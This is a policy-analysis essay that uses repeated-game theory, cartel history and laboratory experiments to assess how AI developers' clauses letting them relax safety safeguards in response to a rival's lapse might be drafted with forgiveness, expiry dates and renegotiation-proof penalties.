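Under contrite tit-for-tat, a player's response depends on who was at fault. Each player starts in good standing and loses it by cutting safeguards without justification. A cut is justified if the player making it is in good standing and the other player is not. A player in bad standing regains good standing by keeping its safeguards for a round, even if the other player cuts.

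Suppose A slips in round 1. In round 2, B responds, and A keeps its full safeguards and accepts the response. Both have full safeguards again in round 3, so A's slip has led to only one retaliation. Every unjustified cut still brings a full response, so the threat keeps its full strength and δ need only be 1/3. A clause could read, "If a rival relaxes its safeguards in response to a lapse of ours, we will repair the lapse and will not treat the rival's relaxation as a trigger." Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has such a rule. Section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework makes no exception for a rival that weakened its safeguards because OpenAI had slipped.

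Contrition fails when a developer doesn't know it was at fault. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) found in *The logic of contrition* that the strategy is much better than tit-for-tat at overcoming errors in carrying out a move but is vulnerable to errors of perception. If A wrongly believes that B has cut its safeguards and cuts its own in response, A thinks its cut is justified, while B sees it as unprovoked. B retaliates, A sees this as a second offence, and the two alternate as before. Contrition therefore suits slips that the developer can't deny, such as a breach it disclosed itself, but doesn't help with a false belief about a competitor's private safeguards.

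### Repeating what worked

A developer using win-stay lose-shift keeps full safeguards if both developers made the same choice in the last round and drops them otherwise. After a slip by A, neither developer has safeguards in round 2, and because their choices now match, both restore them in round 3. The rule corrects slips and misreadings equally well. It deters a cut if δ ≥ 1/2, since a developer that cuts gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in the next round.

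Written as a clause, the win-stay, lose-shift strategy would read: "If we and a rival have both relaxed, we will restore our safeguards. If only one of us has, we will relax ours." The first sentence is a useful way out of a stalemate. Under the second, a developer that had just relaxed its safeguards without cause would keep them relaxed because its rival had not responded, which no company could defend in public. Against a rival that never restores its safeguards, the clause would also leave the developer alternating between full safeguards and none.

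The table compares the strategies by the number of times a developer goes a round without safeguards after one error. This is a rough measure of the harm to the public.

| Strategy | Rounds without safeguards after a slip, including the slip | After a misreading | What deterrence requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | No limit | No limit | δ ≥ 0.33 |
| Generous, g = 0.5 | 2 on average | 1 on average | δ ≥ 0.67 |
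| Tit-for-two-tats | 1 | 0 | δ ≥ 0.58 for a permanent cut; never deters an isolated one |
| Contrite | 2 | No limit | δ ≥ 0.33 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 3 | 3 | δ ≥ 0.5 |

### What tournaments and experiments found

Tit-for-tat is best known for winning two computer tournaments organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which researchers submitted programs that played one another. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, reproduced the second one and found that its field of entrants favoured tit-for-tat, and that other entries do well when there is noise. Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991), in *When in Doubt*, ran a tournament with noise. Tit-for-tat did rather poorly, and the effective strategies generally cooperated more than their partners did.

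Evolutionary simulations also favour generosity. In a 1992 result by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, as summarised by the philosopher Patrick Grim, generous tit-for-tat eventually wins in a world of random error, forgiving about one defection in three. That share is lower than 2/3 because Axelrod's payoffs reward defection more than the ones used here. Molander had already found that some unconditional generosity repairs tit-for-tat without exposing the player to exploitation.

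The best strategy also depends on the strategies other players use. Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared generosity, contrition and win-stay lose-shift in tournaments and simulations. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players who had not adapted to noise, and contrite tit-for-tat was better against players who had. AI developers' clauses are mostly not adapted to noise, since neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's provides for error. This favours generosity for the first developer to revise its clause. But Wu and Axelrod modelled noise as mistakes in carrying out a choice, which contrition handles well, whereas developers probably make more mistakes in observing one another.

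Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied how people behave by having 384 participants at Harvard play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas for real money. After each round there was a 7/8 chance of another. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Players saw their partner's actual move but not the intended one. The benefit of cooperation was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times its cost, and at the highest ratio the researchers also tested error rates of 1/16 and zero.

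| Benefit four times the cost | No errors | Error rate 1/16 | Error rate 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation over all rounds | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| Cooperated again after a partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Returned to cooperation after punishing | 19% | 47% | 32% |
| Estimated share using tit-for-tat | 14% | 4% | 7% |
| Estimated share using tit-for-two-tats or tit-for-three-tats | 0% | 66% | 29% |

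Participants became more patient when they knew that errors happened, and many explained that they had assumed a first defection was a mistake. Patient strategies also earned more points. At an error rate of 1/8 and the highest benefit, tit-for-two-tats earned an expected 29.67 points per game against the mix of strategies people used, compared with 29.01 for tit-for-tat and 23.99 for a strict grim trigger. Always defecting earned 21.04, although 23% of participants did it. There was no sign that anyone used win-stay lose-shift, which would have earned 25.36.

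These results hold only if the benefit of cooperating is large enough. When the benefit was only 1.5 times the cost, participants cooperated in 32% of rounds and always defecting earned the most. A clause can't rely on forgiveness if a rival loses little when the developer relaxes its safeguards. The researchers modelled only slips, so the experiment provides little evidence about misreadings. The main result still seems solid, since FORRT's page on *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* lists one replication, which succeeded.

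### Replacing chance with a rule

Generous tit-for-tat needs a random draw, and a public safety policy can't easily include one. Regulators would find it hard to accept that chance had decided whether a company kept its safeguards. A company that wanted to relax its safeguards could also claim that the draw had permitted it.

Fudenberg and colleagues concluded that most of the patience they observed came from players who looked back over several rounds, rather than from random forgiveness. A rule based on repetition is therefore close to what people already do. The program described in *Accident or intention* used a similar idea in a 2005 tournament with noise. When an opponent's move didn't fit its earlier behaviour, the program waited to see whether the change persisted over the next few moves. It ranked third of 165 entrants, behind two programs that received points from many helper programs.

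A clause can also judge lapses by their severity and forgive small ones. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* that noise reduced cooperation when a partner reciprocated strictly, but that a partner could overcome this by responding slightly more cooperatively than it had been treated. The clause can do the same by subtracting a fixed allowance, say 10 points, from a rival's apparent shortfall before setting the response. Like a 10-point lead under OpenAI's "more protective" condition, the allowance absorbs a constant misreading but lets a rival stay 10 points short indefinitely. A rule based on repetition can't absorb such a misreading, because a biased developer will see a lapse in every round.

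A drafter can combine the two rules and ignore a lapse only if it is both small and rare. If the allowance covers 10 points once in every four rounds, a rival can gain at most 0.1 every four rounds by exploiting it, or 0.025 a round. It could gain 0.1 a round under a severity rule alone, and 0.25 a round under a two-lapse rule over the same four rounds.

### Rivals that plan around the allowance

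Anyone who reads a published clause can work out how far they can lapse without consequence. Fudenberg and colleagues show that this makes tit-for-two-tats unstable, since a player who alternates between cooperating and defecting does better against it than one who always cooperates.

In practice, an estimated 1% or less of their participants alternated in every treatment. Starting with a defection and then playing tit-for-two-tats would have been the best strategy at the highest benefit, but it would have earned only 0.2% more than tit-for-two-tats itself. This is weak reassurance for AI developers, because participants had to guess their partner's strategy, whereas a company's lawyers can read a rival's clause.

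Errors themselves offer better protection, because a rival that deliberately uses up its allowance is one accident away from a response. Fudenberg and colleagues examined a lenient grim trigger, in which a player stops cooperating for good after two consecutive rounds with a defection by either side. Without errors, a player can exploit this strategy by defecting once without punishment. With the highest benefit they examined and an error rate between about 3% and 28%, exploiting it is no longer worthwhile. In the model here, if A misreads 5% of moves, a rival that cuts every fourth round under the two-lapses-in-four rule would lose more than half of its savings to responses triggered by chance.

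A clause can also make the allowance depend on what the rival does after the lapse. In *It's the thought that counts*, an experiment led by Rand and Fudenberg, players could see both what their partners did and what they had intended. Cooperation was about as high as in games without errors, and most players responded only to intentions. Developers can't see each other's intentions, but a company that promptly reports and repairs a failure gives some evidence of its own. A rival exploiting the allowance would have to publicly report one accident after another, and each report would be harder to believe.

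### Few rounds and irreversible lapses

The race to build advanced AI may last only a handful of rounds, far fewer than a tournament. If each round has an even chance of being the last (δ of about 0.48), the limit on generosity falls to 0.31 and tit-for-two-tats can't deter even a permanent cut. Feuds also do less harm in a short race. With 5% of moves misread, a company playing strict tit-for-tat earns an average of 1.92 a round, close to the 2 it would earn without errors. A clause written for the last stage of a race should therefore forgive less than one written for a long competition.

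Even so, a developer doesn't have to wait a whole release cycle to learn whether a lapse was an accident. Commercial contracts often give a party that has broken a term a fixed period to fix the breach, and a clause could give a rival 30 days. A rival that used all 30 days would save only about a sixth of what it would save by going without the safeguard for a full six-month cycle, and the developer would still have most of the cycle in which to respond. The clause might read: "We will not respond to a shortfall of 10 points or less if the rival repairs it within 30 days and we have not excused another of its lapses in the last four release cycles."

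The harder objection to forgiveness is that one lapse could be catastrophic. But forgiving a lapse here only means that the developer keeps its own safeguards. It can still warn governments, publish what it knows and strengthen its defences. Relaxing its safeguards in response would not undo the rival's lapse and would add a second source of danger, so leniency harms the public less here than in most disputes. It does, however, weaken the threat that might have prevented the lapse.

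That threat matters most for lapses a rival can't reverse, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model. A drafter could exclude these from the allowance and lose little, because forgiveness is mainly useful when information is poor, and anyone can confirm that a company has published a model's weights. The hidden safeguards that developers are most likely to misjudge, such as internal monitoring, are also among the easiest to restore. Drafters can therefore limit forgiveness to private, repairable lapses, as long as any response stays above the fixed minimum.

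## How long a relaxation should last

A developer that has relaxed its safeguards in response to a rival's lapse has to decide when to restore them. Under the grim trigger, it never restores them. The alternative is to relax them for a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose B drops all its safeguards for one round. A and B then both go without safeguards for T rounds, after which both return to full safeguards. B saves 1 at first and then earns 0 instead of 2 in each round of the response. The threat deters B if

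2 × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ) ≥ 1

A one-round response therefore requires δ to be at least 0.5. Two rounds require 0.37, and a permanent response requires 0.33. The second round lowers the requirement by 0.13, and all the later ones together lower it by only 0.03. (B loses 2 a round here, and not 3 as under tit-for-tat, because B also drops its own safeguards during the response.)

The response has to last longer if it hurts B less or if B gains more from the cut. It has to last enough rounds, T, for the sum δ + δ² + … + δᵀ to reach c/(b − c). With δ = 0.9 and c = 1, one round is enough when b = 3, two when b = 2 and three when b = 1.5, but no length is enough when b = 1.1. If cutting first also gives B a lasting lead, then with b = 3 the response has to last two rounds when the lead is worth 1 and six when it is worth 7.

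### A short, severe response

A response can also be brief and severe. In *Extremal equilibria of oligopolistic supergames*, Abreu (1986) found that when all members of a cartel suffer a punishment equally, the best punishment has two phases, a "stick" and a "carrot". In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application* (2012), a course chapter on cartels, every firm responds to any cheating by flooding the market for one round, when it may lose money, and then all return to the profitable arrangement. If a firm refuses to flood the market, the stick starts again, so taking part is the quickest way back to good profits.

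The chapter also examines price wars that last several rounds. The most effective long war deters cheating under the same condition as the best one-round punishment, so extra rounds add no deterrence if a single round can be made severe enough.

A can do something similar in the model. Suppose B must restore its safeguards while A stays relaxed for one more round, and A's response starts again if B refuses. If B accepts, it earns −1 for one round and 2 in every round after that. If it refuses, it earns 0 and faces the same choice a round later. Accepting is better for B if δ is at least 1/3. Under the same condition, the prospect of losing 3 in the next round also deters the original cut, so one round deters as well as a permanent response does. Contrite tit-for-tat, from the previous section, works the same way.

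This version depends on B accepting that it was at fault, so a drafter could keep the fixed limit as a fallback. A's relaxation would end after one round if B had restored its safeguards, and after two rounds otherwise. At δ = 0.9, B would lose 2.7 by restoring its safeguards at once and 3.42 by holding out, so it would restore them. Each developer would then have spent one round without safeguards. If B held out, it would spend three rounds without them and A would spend two.

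Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, treats a strategy as an initial path plus a punishment for any departure, including a departure from an earlier punishment. By that standard, the published clauses are far from complete. A drafter who sets an end date also has to specify what happens if one side ignores it.

### Price wars when nobody cheats

Without errors, the length of a threatened response would hardly matter to the public, because a threat that worked would never be carried out. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed how this changes when information is poor. The firms in their model cannot see each other's output. They see only the market price, which falls when a firm overproduces but also when demand is weak. They agree that whenever the price drops below a trigger level, they will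 all compete normally for a fixed period, whatever prices do in the meantime, and then resume colluding.

No firm in the model ever cheats, and every firm knows this, yet price wars keep breaking out. The firms fight them because cheating would pay if they stopped. (They might prefer to call a war off once it has started, which is a separate problem.)

If each normal round has probability p of a false trigger and each response lasts L rounds, responses are in force for a share pL/(1 + pL) of rounds in the long run. The table uses a 5% chance of a false trigger and assumes both developers go without safeguards during the response.

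| Length of response | Lowest δ that deters | B's loss after a complete cut that saves 1 (δ = 0.9) | Share of time in force | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 0.50 | 1.80 | 5% | 1.90 |
| 2 rounds | 0.37 | 3.42 | 9% | 1.82 |
| 3 rounds | 0.34 | 4.88 | 13% | 1.74 |
| 5 rounds | 0.33 | 7.37 | 20% | 1.60 |
| 10 rounds | 0.33 | 11.72 | 33% | 1.33 |
| Permanent | 0.33 | 18.00 | 100% eventually | 0 |

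With six-month rounds, there is a 40% chance that a false alarm triggers a permanent response within five years and an 87% chance within twenty. If each developer has its own 5% chance of a false reading, at least one will raise an alarm in about 10% of normal rounds. Two-round responses are then in force 16% of the time, and ten-round responses 49% of the time.

False alarms also weaken the threat a little, because a rival that behaves well is sometimes punished anyway. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the lowest δ at which the threat deters a rival rises from 0.50 to 0.54 for a one-round response, from 0.37 to 0.39 for a two-round response, and from 0.33 to 0.35 for a permanent one.

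Longer responses do less harm when the rule forgives isolated lapses, because false alarms are rarer. Under the earlier two-lapses-in-four rule, with a false response about once in 140 rounds, ten-round responses would be in force only about 7% of the time. But once false alarms are that rare, a drafter gains little from the extra length unless b is low or the rival could gain a lasting lead.

The firms in Green and Porter's model all see the same price, so they always agree on whether a price war is under way. AI developers judge one another on different evidence, much of it private, so one may think it is responding while the other thinks it is being attacked. Publishing a relaxation's start and end dates would give developers something like a common signal.

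### The railroad and bromine cartels

Green and Porter thought their model fitted the American rail freight industry of the 1880s. The railroads that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast had formed a cartel, the Joint Executive Committee, which was legal at the time. Its members could count one another's rail cars but could not see secret discounts. *A Study of Cartel Stability* (Porter 1983) used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether prices reflected switches between collusion and competition, and found statistical evidence that they did.

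The economist Glenn Ellison said in a lecture that the cartel was in a price war in about 28% of weeks (Ellison, 2022). There were between 8 and 11 wars, and the average rate was 16 cents per hundred pounds during them and 28 cents otherwise. According to Green and Porter, the estimates suggest roughly one war a year, lasting about ten weeks. The cartel recovered from its wars, as the theory of limited punishments predicts.

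It is less clear that the wars deterred cheating. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, found "some support" for Green and Porter's theory. Wars were somewhat more likely after one railroad had an unusually large market share or after total demand was unexpectedly high. But in the lecture he said these triggers were too weak to deter anyone, because a railroad that cheated could gain 10% in market share while raising the chance of a war by only a few percentage points. Either the cartel's manager was too slow to punish and some members did cheat, or the real trigger was something Ellison hadn't measured.

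In *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013) traced the price wars to unexpected movements in New York grain prices and, like Ellison, found little sign that members' market shares triggered the wars. If they are right, the railroads were mostly punishing one another for events outside their control.

The railroads' experience shows that the right length depends on detection. In the model, if A notices only one complete cut in four, a one-round response no longer deters B at δ = 0.9, and A needs three rounds. If it notices one in ten, it needs eight. Poor information therefore calls for longer responses, but it also produces more of the false alarms that make long responses harmful. Better evidence about a rival's safeguards helps more than extra rounds of punishment.

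Levenstein (1996), in *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*, doubts that most price wars worked as Green and Porter describe. She read the internal records of the bromine cartel, which had six price wars between 1885 and 1914. The two she attributes mainly to poor monitoring lasted 12 and 6 weeks. The four she attributes mainly to bargaining over how to divide the profits lasted between 21 and 201 weeks. As the firms gained experience, they collected more information about one another and found other punishments, so they needed price wars less.

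A developer could also use a competitor clause to bargain, keeping its safeguards low until a rival conceded something else, such as the terms of a common standard. The bromine wars suggest that such disputes could last far longer than responses to a suspected lapse. A fixed end date prevents this, provided the developer can't renew the relaxation for reasons unrelated to the original lapse.

### What people do in experiments

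In laboratory games, Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* found that when no threat could make cooperation worthwhile, players cooperated less as they gained experience, until few did so at all. Their 2018 survey of such experiments, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, also finds cooperation more likely when the conditions can support it. But meeting the threshold doesn't guarantee cooperation, which is a reason to prefer two rounds to one when δ is only just above 0.5.

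Researchers disagree about which cooperative strategies people use, and estimates of how common each strategy is vary between experiments with no obvious pattern. The best guide to how long a relaxation should last when errors occur is still the experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, which suggests that people punish for less time when they know that some of their punishments are mistakes.

### Writing an expiry date

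OpenAI's closest equivalent to an end date is the yearly review of its framework. If a round is six months, the review falls every two rounds, which happens to match the two-round response. A review is weaker than an expiry date because the relaxation continues if the review ends without a decision, whereas after an expiry date the old safeguards return unless somebody acts. The difference matters because a developer saves money in every round that it stays relaxed.

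A clause could read: "A relaxation ends after two release cycles or twelve months, whichever comes first. The previous safeguards then apply again without any further decision." The calendar limit is necessary because the developer controls its own release dates and could lengthen a cycle. The developer should also start restoring the safeguards before the deadline, since one that takes three months to rebuild won't otherwise be ready when the relaxation ends.

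Renewal rules are harder to draft. A clause might let a developer renew a relaxation if its rival still falls short. But if A and B both have this clause and both have relaxed, each will find on the expiry date that the other still falls short. Both will renew, and the two-round response will become permanent. The firms in Green and Porter's model avoid this by ignoring prices during a price war and returning to their agreement together.

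A developer could do the same by restoring its safeguards first and relaxing again only if the rival fell short after the return date. In the model, this doesn't weaken deterrence. If B never restores its safeguards, it earns 3 in each round when A restores its own and 0 in the two rounds after that. The threat still deters B if δ is at least 0.37, the same threshold as for a single cut. A loses 1 in each round when it keeps its safeguards and B doesn't, and the public gets A's full safeguards in one round out of three. If B fails to return, A may also need a more gradual way to restore its safeguards, but that doesn't justify leaving the first relaxation open-ended.

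Requiring fresh evidence for each relaxation also limits the effect of random mistakes. If a developer wrongly concludes 5% of the time that its rival has fallen short, and the errors are independent, a false alarm has a 1 in 20 chance of leading to a second relaxation and a 1 in 400 chance of leading to a third. A biased developer will still find a new lapse every time, but because it must restore its safeguards before relaxing them again, they are relaxed in at most two rounds out of three. That is a poor result, but better than a relaxation that never ends.

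The length could also depend on the size of the lapse. Green and Porter mention that firms might make a price war longer if the price had fallen further below the trigger. A clause could allow one cycle of relaxation for a moderate shortfall and two for a large one. This would restore some of the incentive to keep cuts small, which wholesale relaxation removes.

### Relaxations that nobody can undo

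An expiry date only works if the developer can return to its old safeguards. If A responds to B's lapse by publishing a dangerous model's weights, the response is permanent, as in a grim trigger strategy, whatever date the clause sets. A can no longer offer to restore its safeguards for that model in exchange for B restoring its own. And if the lapse turns out to have been a false alarm, A can't correct the mistake.

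Many relaxations are only partly reversible. If A weakens the security around its weights, an expiry date limits how long the weights are exposed but can't bring back a stolen copy. With a 2% chance of theft per round, the risk is 4% over two rounds and 18% over ten.

Relaxing safeguards on a widely deployed capability is only partly reversible. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restore the filters at any time, but by then customers may have built products that depend on the unfiltered version, and some users may already have the dangerous information they wanted. If a tenth of every 50-point relaxation could not be reversed, each response would permanently remove 5 points of safeguards, and twenty false alarms would remove them all.

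Relaxing monitoring can have effects that outlast the relaxation, even though monitoring looks easy to restore. Suppose A trains a model with reduced monitoring during a relaxation. When the relaxation expires, A can monitor its next training run properly, but it still has a model whose training nobody watched closely. A clause should therefore cover what the developer made during the relaxation as well as what it does afterwards. It could require any such model to pass the checks that the old safeguards would have demanded before the developer continues to use or sell it. For some checks on training, the only way to comply may be to train the model again, which would be a strong reason not to relax them.

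The simplest rule is to exclude any step that the developer couldn't reverse by the expiry date. This would rule out publishing weights or weakening their security, which the fixed minimum described earlier already protects against. For other safeguards, the clause could require the developer to state beforehand how it would restore them and how long that would take. If the developer can't give a date, the clause shouldn't apply. Excluding irreversible steps gives up some deterrence, because a rival may fear those most, but that loss is justified for the same reason as with the fixed minimum.

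A rival's lapse can be irreversible too. If B publishes a dangerous model's weights, the model stays available from then on. A renewal rule based on availability would therefore keep A's safeguards relaxed forever, even if B has behaved well since. Only a new lapse by B should justify another relaxation.

B's public model may still make some of A's misuse filters pointless, which is a separate reason to relax them. If the clause limits that exception by capability, as suggested for the fixed minimum, the exception needs no end date, because it lapses as soon as A releases a model more dangerous than B's.

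## Whether the threat survives a chance to renegotiate

Even if the agreed response is temporary, neither developer may want to start it when the time comes. Suppose B drops its safeguards in round 1, and the agreed response is for both developers to go without safeguards for the next two rounds. Each would earn 0 instead of 2 per round, a total loss of 3.8 each at δ = 0.9. Before round 2 starts, B can apologise and suggest that they carry on as before. A has good reason to agree, because giving up another 3.8 won't recover what it lost in round 1. But if B foresees this, it can save 1 by dropping its safeguards without being punished, and it can do the same again later.

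The threat is weak because A and B would both rather call off the whole episode. It is not a bluff, since A saves 1 in any round in which it relaxes, so B can believe that A would relax on its own.

### A test for punishments

*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) examines which threats still work when players can renegotiate after someone has cheated. Roughly, an arrangement is renegotiation-proof if the players never reach a point where all of them would do better by switching to another part of the same arrangement, such as the part that applied before the offence.

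A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by departing alone at any point, even in the middle of a punishment. A continuation equilibrium is what those strategies prescribe from some point onward, given what happened before. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is *weakly renegotiation-proof* if none of its continuation equilibria is strictly better for every player than another. Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, independently proposed the same condition, which they called internal consistency.

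Mutual relaxation fails this test. Each developer expects an average payoff of 2 a round while both keep their safeguards, but 2δᵀ a round at the start of a mutual relaxation lasting T rounds. That is less than 2 however short the relaxation is, so both would gain by agreeing to skip it.

Matching also fails if both developers do it. Suppose each copies half of the other's shortfall and B cuts by 20 points for one round. A gains 0.1 from its 10-point response but loses 0.15 a round later, when B answers by relaxing by 5 points. Over the whole chain at δ = 0.9, A ends up about 0.04 worse off than if it had ignored the cut, and B about 0.32 worse off. In general, A loses by responding whenever δbm is greater than c, which is also the condition for matching to deter.

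The test is called weak because some bad arrangements pass it. For example, if two developers never keep any safeguards, their arrangement has only one continuation, so it contains no alternative that both would prefer. Farrell and Maskin therefore also define a strong version, in which no continuation may be worse for both players than some other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium.

### One round of penance

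Farrell and Maskin found that, when players are patient, a punishment survives renegotiation if it leaves the offender with less than it earns under the agreement, even when the offender responds as well as it can, and gives the injured player at least what the agreement gives. In one of their examples, a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here, the punishment is for the offender to cooperate for a while as the injured player defects, and then both cooperate again.

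For the two developers, this means that B restores full safeguards, while A keeps its own relaxed for one more round and then restores them. The previous section used the same arrangement to show that one harsh round can deter as well as a permanent response. The table gives each developer's total earnings from round 2 onward, in round-2 terms, at δ = 0.9.

| After B's complete cut in round 1 | A earns | B earns |
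|---|---|---|
| Both forget it | 20 | 20 |
| Both relax for one round | 18 | 18 |
| Both relax for two rounds | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Both relax for good | 0 | 0 |
| B restores its safeguards while A stays relaxed for one round | 21 | 17 |

Penance is the only response in the table that A prefers to forgetting. A earns 3 instead of 2 in the penance round, so B can't make an offer that suits them both.

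B must also be willing to go through with it. B accepts if δ is at least 1/3, as shown in the previous section, and the same condition deters the original cut.

Economists credit this solution largely to Eric van Damme. His *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1986) shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that is better for each than going it alone, using punishments that always leave the punisher better off. *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989), a short reply to him, confirms that the chance to renegotiate does not raise the discount factor that cooperation requires. *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) later identified an error in Farrell and Maskin's general proof and repaired it with slightly more demanding conditions. The results for the two developers here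 don't rely on that proof.

Cooperation survives renegotiation unusually easily in the Prisoner's Dilemma, though. When two firms compete on price, Farrell and Maskin find that full collusion survives only if each firm gets almost a third of the profits. In a variant of rock-paper-scissors, no cooperation survives at all. Penance works in the Prisoner's Dilemma because A gains from relaxing its safeguards while B is careful. A would rather forgive B if relaxing would drive away A's customers, or if the race is a Stag Hunt, in which A prefers safeguards whenever B has them. This matters less in a Stag Hunt, since B has no wish to cut safeguards in the first place.

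### Penance as a clause

A drafter could write: "Our relaxation ends one release cycle after we verify that the rival has restored its safeguards. If the rival complies, it will not treat our relaxation during that cycle as a lapse." The second sentence cannot bind the rival, so the rival needs a matching sentence in its own policy. Contrite tit-for-tat has the same rule against treating a justified punishment as a lapse.

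If the clock starts at verification, A earns an extra 1 for every round it delays verification. Delay also makes B less willing to cooperate, because B accepts one round of penance if δ is at least 0.33, but two rounds require 0.58 and three require 0.69. A company that thinks each round has an even chance of being the last (δ of about 0.48) would accept one round and refuse two. The clause should therefore give A a deadline, perhaps 30 days from receiving the rival's evidence, after which A must treat the safeguards as restored unless it can say what is missing.

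The two-round limit on any relaxation, suggested earlier, can also weaken the threat. If B holds out through the first round, neither developer has safeguards in the second, and both would gain by calling that round off. B would then lose 2 in a single round, worth 1.8 when it made the cut, instead of 3. That is still more than the 1 it saved, but the threat now deters B only if δ ≥ 1/2. A limit is probably worthwhile anyway, because without one A could stay relaxed for years against a rival that never gives in.

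Some theorists think that people can resist the urge to renegotiate even when a punishment hurts everyone. Farrell and Maskin describe a theory by Geir Asheim in which an offender doesn't ask for leniency because the other player could agree, cheat under the new deal and then insist on the old rules. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* models the proposals themselves. In that model, a proposal to forgive can fail because making it worsens the proposer's future and improves that of the player who refuses. A clause could use this idea by requiring a developer to publish any private request from a rival to overlook a lapse, which would make rivals think harder about asking.

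Private bargaining may also favour the wrong company. *Strategic Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Safronov, 2025) proposes a renegotiation procedure for a class of two-player games. Under this procedure, each player's payoff is proportional to what it would gain by abandoning cooperation. If AI developers bargained this way, the one that finds safeguards more burdensome would get better terms.

### Paying a developer to relax

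Penance is credible because A profits from it, but that profit is also the main objection to it. A developer that earns more when it catches a rival than when everyone complies may put more effort into finding violations than into preventing them.

How serious this is depends on the size of A's response. A complete cut by B lowers A's payoff by 3, and a full round of penance restores only 0.9 of that, so A would much rather B had kept its safeguards. But if A may drop all its safeguards for one round after any lapse, a 20-point cut by B lowers A's payoff by 0.6 and the response raises it by 0.9. A then gains from every lapse smaller than 30 points and has little reason to warn B that its filters are failing. This problem disappears if A's response is proportional to the lapse, because each point that B cuts lowers A's payoff by 0.03 and the response restores at most 0.009.

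Proportionality doesn't help if A invents a lapse by its rival, which costs A nothing and lets it save money. The rival wouldn't accept a penance for something it hadn't done, so the two would keep retaliating against each other.

A drafter can take most of the profit out of penance without losing its credibility. A only needs to do at least as well as it would by forgiving B, so it could give away nearly all of the 1 it saves. Anthropic's 2024 footnote loosely resembles this, since it tied a relaxation to significant spending on the case for regulation. A clause could require the developer to spend what it saves on safety research that anyone can use, or on outside audits of its own models.

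The public is still exposed during the penance round. If a complete cut does *h* of harm per round, penance adds *h* after the offence, compared with 4*h* for a two-round mutual relaxation. For misuse, this comparison understates the relative harm of penance, because an attacker needs only one unguarded model and would use A's while B's filters were back in place. A's relaxation can be smaller than a complete cut, since 37 points is enough to deter at δ = 0.9. But any government would want A to skip the penance once B had repaired its safeguards, and a government that regularly persuaded A to do so would bring back the original problem.

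### Costs that lower nobody's safeguards

It would be better to penalize B in some other way. In the model, a response that reduces B's payoff by at least 1.11 in the round after a complete cut deters the cut at δ = 0.9, whatever form the loss takes. A smaller loss can replace part of a relaxation. If B loses 0.5 through other means, A has to relax by only about 20 points instead of 37.

Such a response has to pass the same test as relaxation. If it costs A anything, both developers would prefer to drop it.

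| Response | What it costs the offender | Would the injured developer rather drop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the evidence | Customers, recruits and standing, by an uncertain amount | Usually not, since it costs little and may win customers |
| Reporting to a regulator | Investigation, fines, closer supervision | Possibly, but it can't recall the report |
| Ending one-way sharing of research | Whatever the research was worth | No, if sharing brought it nothing |
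| Ending a mutual exchange of research | The same | Yes, because it loses the other side's work |

A report to a regulator is the only option in the table that stops the two companies from settling the matter between themselves, because an official then has the evidence. It works only if the official can act on it, and California's fines of up to $1 million per violation are small for a leading AI company. The law also doesn't set how strong safeguards must be, so a company could presumably weaken them without a fine if its published framework allowed it.

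Withdrawing research can backfire. If A stops sharing a method for detecting dangerous behaviour in models, B will find it harder to restore its safeguards, which further harms the public. A could instead withhold things that help B's business, such as engineering tools or early access to A's models, and keep sharing safety work.

Publicity costs the least of these, but its effect is the hardest to estimate. It should hurt a company that sells itself on trust, but it may do nothing to one whose customers don't care. A company can also exaggerate a rival's failings to win business, so it should publish its evidence as well as its conclusion.

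### When cheaters have to face the people they cheated

The closest evidence on publicity comes from an experiment on price collusion. Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, had students at Case Western Reserve University play a two-period pricing game for money, 20 times, with a new partner each time. If both chose the high price throughout, each earned 180 points. A player who undercut the other in the first period earned 144 if both then chose the low price as punishment, but 234 if both chose the high price instead. In theory, players who can talk between the periods will always agree to skip the punishment, so nobody should cooperate in the first period.

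After one player cheated on an agreement, at least one of the pair suggested returning to the high price in 89% of the conversations, and 64% of those pairs then achieved it. Cheating therefore cost less money than in the other versions of the game with communication. Yet cooperation was higher than in any of those versions and never declined. In the version where players could chat only before the first period, the share choosing the high price fell sharply before recovering to 72% in the last game.

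Cooper and Kühn's explanation is that the second conversation let victims say what they thought. In 73% of cases the cheated player scolded the cheater, often harshly; one wrote, "You know, they shoot you for that in Texas." Of the 76 players, 56 were never scolded, and they cheated on only 2% of their agreements. The other 20 cheated on 49% of theirs, and on 52% after being scolded. So scolding seems to restrain people who already dislike it but not the rest. Cooper and Kühn call the first claim an educated guess, because the players who were never scolded had no chance to show how they would react.

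They also doubt that the result carries over to companies, where groups make the decisions and people may feel they owe more to colleagues than to a rival firm. A formal notice may also hurt less than an angry message. In a follow-up experiment, players could send only prewritten messages after someone cheated, and this neither raised nor lowered cooperation.

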